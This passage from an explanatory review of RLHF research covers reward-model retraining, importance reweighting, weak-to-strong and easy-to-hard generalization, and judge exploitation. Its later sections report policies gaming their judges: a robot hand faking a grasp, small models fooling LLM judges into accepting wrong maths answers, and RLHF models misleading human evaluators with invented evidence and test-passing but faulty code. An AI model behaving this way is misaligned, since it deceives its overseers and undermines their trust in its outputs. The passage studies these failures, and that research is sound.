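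Bai and colleagues ran this control because their online reward model had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier one. They trained one policy with the 44,000 base comparisons and another with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Both policies had the same settings and total number of comparisons, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

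This is good evidence that comparisons of better outputs are more useful per label. It doesn't isolate the effect of iterating, because half of the newer comparisons came from best-of-n sampling of the starting policy, without any reinforcement learning. Each policy's training prompts came partly from its own comparisons, so the two policies trained on different conversations. The team also thinks the crowdworkers probably got better at their job during the project, so the newer labels may have been more accurate.

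Wolf and colleagues used the same simulated judge throughout their experiment. In their "latest only" setting, the reward model was trained on as many comparisons in round four as in round one, but the responses came from a policy that had already been through three rounds. The later reward model produced a much better policy and prevented the collapse. However, producing those responses had already required the labels from the three earlier rounds. The experiment didn't test whether collecting all 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses would have worked as well.

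In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared methods by the total number of labels used. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stood in for human judges. It chose randomly with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response it scored lower, as people do.

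| Method | When the reward model and policy change | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the comparisons | Two from the starting policy |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 comparisons, retraining from the start on all of them | Two from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 comparisons | Two of 16 from the current policy, chosen at random |
| Online with exploration | After every 64 comparisons | The two of 16 whose comparison should be most informative |

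The periodic method pools all the data and restarts the policy each time, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The team measured each policy by how often the judge preferred its responses to those of the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. With the same number of comparisons, all three methods that refreshed the responses did much better than the offline method. The method with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000.

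The team saved versions of the offline policy throughout training and kept the one that did best on a separate test set. That version was still worse than the refreshed policies, so overoptimisation late in training doesn't explain the gap.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The exploration method looks for pairs of responses where the reward model's prediction is uncertain. To measure this, Asghari and colleagues attached to the reward model 100 small networks that each give a slightly different score. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the method asks the judge to compare the pair for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most.

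One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The method gave the lowest priority to comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", because it matters little which the judge prefers. It chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral", which are different answers. This strategy is similar to adding the comparison of (3, 200) with (2, 500) in the earlier example.

The researchers project that with a million comparisons, their method would match offline RLHF with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. The tenfold gain is a measurement, but this one is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate w after n comparisons to

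w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each method. Under this formula, the share of contests that a policy loses keeps shrinking as a power of n. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 comparisons, so the billion lies 5,000 times beyond the data. Nothing in the experiment tests whether the formula still holds there.

Asghari and colleagues also found that a policy can collapse for reasons other than a bad ranking. Earlier online methods improved for a while, then suddenly got worse. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal the policy receives for each response, without changing how the reward model learned. Slowing the learning or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. Some declines blamed on the reward model may therefore come from how the policy learns from its scores.

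### Updating the scores without new labels

New comparisons take time and money to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) asked whether existing comparisons could be used better as the policy changes, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Their method rests on the assumption that a reward model can't match people's judgements everywhere. Ordinary training makes it most accurate on responses that the starting policy wrote often. When the policy changes, the reward model should become more accurate on the responses that the new policy writes. The method therefore retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but gives each one the weight

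w = (probability of the preferred response now / probability at the start) × (probability of the rejected response now / probability at the start)

Importance weighting gives a preference pair more weight in training when the current policy is more likely to write its responses than the policy that generated the data. If the current policy is five times as likely to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts ten times. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and bounded weights, the retrained reward model becomes the best available one for the current policy's outputs. In a toy problem with a very small network, ordinary training stalled, while two or three rounds of reweighting led to a nearly perfect policy.

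For language models, the team started with 278,496 labelled pairs from the starting policy and used a leading open reward model as the gold reward. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold reward preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Policy and task | Standard RLHF | With reweighting, three stages |
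|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. The first row averages three runs, and the other rows come from one run each.

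Most of the improvement may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. The method changes the penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate test on summaries, standard RLHF reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The penalty change therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points come from a single run, and the standard method's results varied by 2.7 points (one standard deviation) between runs in the main experiment.

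The weights in the language experiments were also almost equal. Very uneven weights make training unstable, so the team raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10 into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. The policy's win rate varied little when the team increased the exponent to 0.01 or 0.03, and every setting beat standard RLHF. But it's hard to see how weights this close to 1 could change a reward model much.

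Even ideal weights can only change how much each existing comparison counts. By the earlier calculation, 278,496 pairs of independent responses would contain, on average, about 0.28 pairs in which both responses come from the starting policy's best thousandth. If the data contains no such pairs, reweighting can't teach the reward model to rank those responses against each other, though it may make better use of examples near the top of the training range.

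### Which mistakes fresh comparisons correct

The equal-label experiments support the claim that old reward models' scores for better outputs need correcting. They don't show what the mistake is, because they measure the quality of the trained policy, not how well the reward model ranks pairs above its old training range. The old reward model could have overrated unfamiliar bad responses, misranked excellent ones, or scored excellent ones too close together to guide reinforcement learning. Comparing the new policy's responses would help with all three problems.

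The largest improvements seem to come from catching unfamiliar bad responses. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies received a negative gold reward, so their reward model was giving high scores to poor responses, and fresh comparisons trained later reward models to recognize those responses as poor. Asghari and colleagues' results are more relevant to excellent responses, because the offline method lost even when the team picked its best version. But its reward model may also have wasted training by rewarding exploits before that point.

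A more direct test would have one round's reward model rank pairs of responses from the next round's policy, using only pairs in which both responses are better than any the reward model was trained on. The refreshed reward model would rank the same pairs, and the difference in accuracy would show how much the old one had failed to extrapolate. A judge would have to label the pairs, and unless both reward models had the same amount of training data, part of any gap would come from the refreshed model's extra labels.

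In practice, iterated RLHF limits how far the reward model must extrapolate. Each round adds some pairs of outputs better than any in the earlier training data, so the reward model needs to extrapolate only as far as one round of training moves the policy. Smaller steps shorten that distance, which may be one reason why updating after every 64 comparisons works so well.

Fresh comparisons also cover only the kinds of response that policies write. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on model-written replies alone. In one test, the models strongly preferred a person's confident but subtly wrong explanation of the US presidential election to a reply that admitted not knowing. The team suggests that the models may have erred because the text came from an unfamiliar source.

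The method also needs judges who can rank the new outputs. The simulated judges in these experiments were larger than the policies they judged, and the same judge decided which policy was best at the end. Human judges don't stay more capable than the policies for long. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Weekly comparisons of better-written replies would not have taught the reward model to penalise those links, because the crowdworkers supplying the new labels were rewarding them.

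## Can a reward model outgrow the people or models that labelled its data?

Retraining on new comparisons adds better outputs to the training data, but the labels still come from the same judges. Researchers disagree about how much a policy can improve when it is trained on the judgement of people less capable than itself.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that judging outputs is easier than producing them, so people can steer a policy well past the point where they could write its outputs themselves. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea. It has a precise form in computer science, where checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, however, that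 if a person's judgement decides the reward, the policy can't discover a strategy whose merit that person fails to see. They would instead tie rewards to measurable consequences in the world.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different limits. Someone who can't cook can still tell which of two soups tastes better, and a chef who trains on her choices may come to cook far better than she does. But the chef has no reason to develop flavours that she can't taste. Leike's argument is about the first point, and Silver and Sutton's is about the second. Casper and colleagues accept both. They count the ease of judging among the main advantages of RLHF, but they also call people's trouble judging difficult tasks fundamental, meaning that only a method that is no longer RLHF could fully overcome it.

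There is also a third possibility, which is that a reward model fitted to her choices ends up with better taste than she has.

### How a student could beat its teacher

A reward model can outgrow its labellers by averaging out their mistakes. If each labeller picks the better of two answers 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of eleven labellers is right about 97% of the time. A reward model's training data seldom includes eleven votes on one pair, but it includes many similar pairs, and fitting one rule to all of them has much the same effect.

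Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse answer hides a mistake that most people miss. If labellers get 30% of those pairs right and 75% of the rest, a single labeller is right 66% of the time overall. A reward model that has learned the majority verdict for each kind of pair gets every ordinary pair right and every pair with a hidden mistake wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. It is more accurate than a single labeller overall, but less accurate on the pairs with hidden mistakes.

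As the policy makes fewer ordinary mistakes, pairs with hidden mistakes become a larger share of the pairs the reward model judges. Once that share exceeds about 45%, the reward model is less accurate than a single labeller.

Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping in the images. More annotators would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same images.

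The other way a reward model can outperform its labellers is by drawing on knowledge from pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reason in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. As with the pretrained features discussed earlier, the labels then only have to pick out what the model already knows, so flawed labels may be enough.

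*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes part of this precise for regression, where labels are numbers instead of choices. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels has a lower error than the weak model by at least the amount the two disagree. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. The disagreement comes from mistakes that the strong model did not copy, so a strong model that copies the weak model exactly does not improve on it.

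Experiments with weak models as teachers may overestimate how well a model can avoid learning the errors in human labels. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong model may lack the features it would need to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will probably represent human behaviour in detail. Copying people's mistakes would then be easier than copying a small model's.

### From easy problems to hard ones

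People can label easy problems reliably, so one test is to train a reward model on those alone and use it on harder ones. Sun and colleagues did this with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They used the worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The models were versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The reward models learned from labels marking whole solutions or single steps as right or wrong, rather than from comparisons.

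Sun and colleagues first used a reward model to choose among sampled solutions. Each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy solved 52.5% of 500 test problems from all five levels. With equal votes and 256 samples, a policy of the same size solved 46.0% after training on the easy levels and 46.4% after training on all levels. The larger number of samples may explain some of the difference, but weighted voting also beat equal voting at the same number of samples, and by more on the harder levels. Sun and colleagues think overoptimisation may explain why keeping only the highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting.

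They then used reward models in reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter policy in two versions of the experiment. The first version used PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps of the solutions. The second used MetaMath, for which a program had estimated the marks.

| Training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
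|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy questions, with the answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all questions, with the reward model and the easy answer key | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on all questions, with the full answer key | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |

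The main result, in the third row, is that the MetaMath policy solved 34.0% of all the problems. The best earlier result, which used human supervision at every level, was 33.0%.

But most of the improvement was on the easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard (levels 4 and 5). From the first row to the third, the PRM800K policy solved 48 more problems (41 easy, 7 hard) and the MetaMath policy solved 26 more (23 easy, 3 hard). Compared with training on easy questions alone, adding the hard questions and the reward model solved two more hard problems with each dataset, which could be chance.

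The last row is more favourable to the reward model. A policy rewarded by a model trained only on easy problems did better on hard problems than a policy rewarded using the true answers to them. This is likely because a policy that almost always fails gets very little guidance from an answer key, while scores for each step can still separate its better failed attempts from its worse ones.

Sun and colleagues also ran tests on programming problems from the APPS benchmark, where the reward model's own contribution is easier to see. Code Llama, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked one. The team also reported how often at least one of the 16 was correct, which is the highest success rate any selection method could reach.

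| Difficulty | One random program | Reward model's choice of 16 | Perfect choice of 16 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures. The reward model was about as useful on interview problems as on the introductory ones it was trained on. The competition row depends on one problem out of 100, so it means little. The shares for a smaller version of the model were 29%, 44% and 50%, so the estimates are rough, but neither version was clearly worse on interview problems than on introductory ones.

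One explanation is that the solution to a hard problem is largely a longer chain of familiar kinds of steps, much as a high-scoring game of Breakout contained more of the broken bricks that T-REX had learned to reward. Sun and colleagues found some evidence for this. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed more closely with the marks for individual steps than with the answer key, so it had apparently learned to judge the reasoning.

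Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found strong transfer in models that answer questions instead of scoring answers. They measured

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

with all three accuracies taken on hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the ratio is 80%. On four sets of questions, from primary-school science to college-level science and mathematics, it was usually between 70% and 100%. It held across several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, but the team warns that it may fall when the gap between easy and hard is large enough.

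Some of the training consisted of only ten solved examples in the prompt. Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so it must already have learned the physics in pretraining, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. This explanation, which Hase and colleagues also suggest, implies that easy examples can't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

### When a weaker model supplies the labels

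Burns and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a small model and the reward model's network with a much larger one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

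where the student is the large model trained on the small one's labels and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If a teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 75%, a student that recovers half of the gap scores 67.5%, and one that recovers a fifth scores 63%.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) describes experiments in which models from the GPT-4 family, the students, were trained on labels from weaker models, their teachers. The experiments covered 22 language tasks such as judging sentiment, chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model. Students consistently beat their teachers. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also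 encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the teacher.

Burns and colleagues got much poorer results on reward modelling and concluded that simple RLHF will probably scale badly to models more capable than people. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than 50% of the performance gap on language tasks but rarely more than 20% on reward modelling. Its three groups of tasks match those of Burns and colleagues, and the ChatGPT comparisons are internal to OpenAI, so it may be restating their result rather than reporting a second experiment.

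Burns and colleagues improved the reward-modelling result most by training the student further on the text of the data, without any preference labels, before training it on the weak labels. That suggests part of the problem was that the student's representations did not make the preferred qualities easy enough to pick out. It also fits the idea that weak labels select among features the model already has. The mixture of qualities that ChatGPT's raters preferred is probably a less clear feature of ordinary text than sentiment is.

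### When the preference data changes

Burns and colleagues tested their students on data much like the training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested weak-to-strong reward models on preference datasets that the models had not trained on. They used three datasets about helpfulness, three about harmlessness, and two pairs of open models, each with a teacher of 1 to 2 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. They trained the teacher and student on one dataset and tested them on all three of that kind.

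The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful (new) | UltraFeedback (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, correct labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong student, teacher's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
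| Strong model, correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset itself | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student does well on the familiar data but barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. In another case, a student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data but had no lead on a second harmlessness dataset.

Every model was less accurate on new datasets, including the teacher and the strong model trained on correct labels. Ordinary students still beat their teachers on those datasets in 22 of the 24 combinations, and their average lead was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on familiar data. These figures support a narrower conclusion than Le and colleagues' claim that weak supervision fails to transfer.

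The team separated the effect of weak labels from the effect of changing datasets. On new data, the ordinary student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels from that dataset. The gap was still 5.2 points when the student's training labels were correct, so the change of dataset accounted for that much and the weak labels for the other 1.2 points. If this holds more widely, a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data depends less on its labeller than on the kinds of comparison it was trained on.

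Anchoring, the method in the third row, penalises the student for moving its internal representations away from their pretrained values. It reduced the performance lost to weak labels on new data to 0.2 points. This is further evidence that the useful knowledge comes from pretraining and that training on one narrow dataset can damage it, though anchoring did not help in every combination.

The datasets differ in their prompts, raters and answer lengths. Preferred answers average 56 tokens (pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. No dataset is simply a better version of another, so the experiment tests unfamiliar comparisons rather than comparisons between better outputs. Some gaps between teacher and ceiling were also tiny. In one case the teacher scored 71.1% and the ceiling was 71.3%, which leaves almost nothing for a student to recover.

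### Does the judge's skill or its lead over the policy matter more?

These experiments measured the accuracy of a fixed reward model. In use, training a policy against the reward model pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. One theory is that the policy starts to exploit these mistakes when it catches up with the reward model, so the gap between them determines how soon this happens. If so, a team could prevent exploitation by keeping its reward model well ahead of the policy. Another theory is that the timing depends only on the reward model.

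Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two using school maths problems and 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies were small Qwen models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The judges were ordinary language models that marked each final answer right or wrong, given the problem and solution but not the correct answer. They had not been trained as reward models, so the experiment is only an analogy.

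The table gives the results for the smaller policy. The second column is the judge's pairwise accuracy on right and wrong answers before training.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% |
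| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 76% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% |

The policy exploited all of these judges, even though each was larger than the policy. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge still accepted 89% of the wrong answers from a policy a fifteenth of its size. The strongest judge accepted one answer from the larger policy in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

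The policies did not detectably get better at maths. Their accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 points in any combination. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with the true answers as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were the problem for that policy. The smaller one showed no clear gain even with true answers.

Wang compared two combinations, chosen in advance, to test whether the size gap between judge and policy determines how soon exploitation starts. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of its policy, and in the other, the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size. If the gap determined the timing, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But the first lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 training steps, and the second after about 90.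 A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction.

This counts against the gap account, but not decisively. Across all 12 combinations, the judge's initial accuracy was clearly related to how deeply the policy eventually fooled it. There were too few data to tell the two accounts apart on how soon this happened. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was about as good at the problems as the policy was. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a policy much more capable than its judge, the case that worries Silver and Sutton.

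### When people are the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect on human judges. In one task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program for an algorithmic problem. Both tasks have independent answers that could serve as the gold reward.

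Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

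The team trained the policies on three different rewards. For the passages, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. For the programs, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. The team had noticed that its judges mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

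| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before RLHF | Judges' error rate after RLHF | Rise in wrong answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Passages, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

The models became barely more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the second row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and passed the tests that judges wrote while failing other tests.

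Chatbot Arena votes come from many people, so a reward model trained on them should have averaged out individual carelessness. The remaining errors were enough for a policy to learn arguments that also fooled new judges, as we would expect if many voters share the same weaknesses. This is worse than failing to improve on the labellers, because people judged the policy's later outputs less accurately than its earlier ones.

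The answer key for the passages came from several people who read them without a time limit, so people can judge these questions well if they take long enough. The experiment therefore shows a ceiling on hurried judgement, and it used policies with only 7 billion parameters. But most RLHF relies on hurried judgement. Wang found the same pattern with language models as judges, and cites a similar result by Zhou (2026), in which a policy trained on its own judgements won more approval without becoming more accurate.

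### Harder problems and better answers

Reward models have most clearly outgrown their labels when trained on easy problems and tested on harder ones. Labellers can be almost perfectly reliable on the easy problems, and an answer key can show whether the reward model is right about problems the labellers could not have solved. Judging answers to harder problems is different from recognising better answers, because "correct" means the same for a level 5 competition problem as for a level 1 problem, and a rule for checking steps that works on one can work on the other.

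An open question, such as how a town should prepare for floods, has none of these advantages, and there is no answer key to check plans against. The easy comparisons mostly involve plans with obvious faults, and labellers may overlook what makes an excellent plan better than a good one, such as how well it anticipates residents' reactions.

Like the best-of-n experiments on maths and programming, the tests on hard problems only measure whether a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so they include no pairs of correct answers that are both better than any the model was trained on.

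The experiments of Burns and colleagues and of Le and colleagues come closer, because their reward models had to learn preferences between answers to open questions. But a label counted as correct if it matched a human preference or, in UltraFeedback, GPT-4's, so a reward model that judged better than people would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. These experiments did show a reward model outgrowing a weaker model that labelled its data, but they can't show one outgrowing people.

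Some open questions can be checked with time. A flood plan can be judged after a flood, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. Silver and Sutton have rewards based on such outcomes in mind, but these arrive slowly, and many qualities of an essay never produce a measurable result.

A quicker test, which researchers call sandwiching, would use two groups of people with different levels of skill. Ordinary readers could compare stories to train a reward model, and professional editors, with no time limit, could rank pairs of stories that are all better than any in the training data. If the reward model's choices on those pairs matched the editors' more often than the readers' choices did, it would have judged better than its labellers on a task with no single right answer. None of these studies ran that test.
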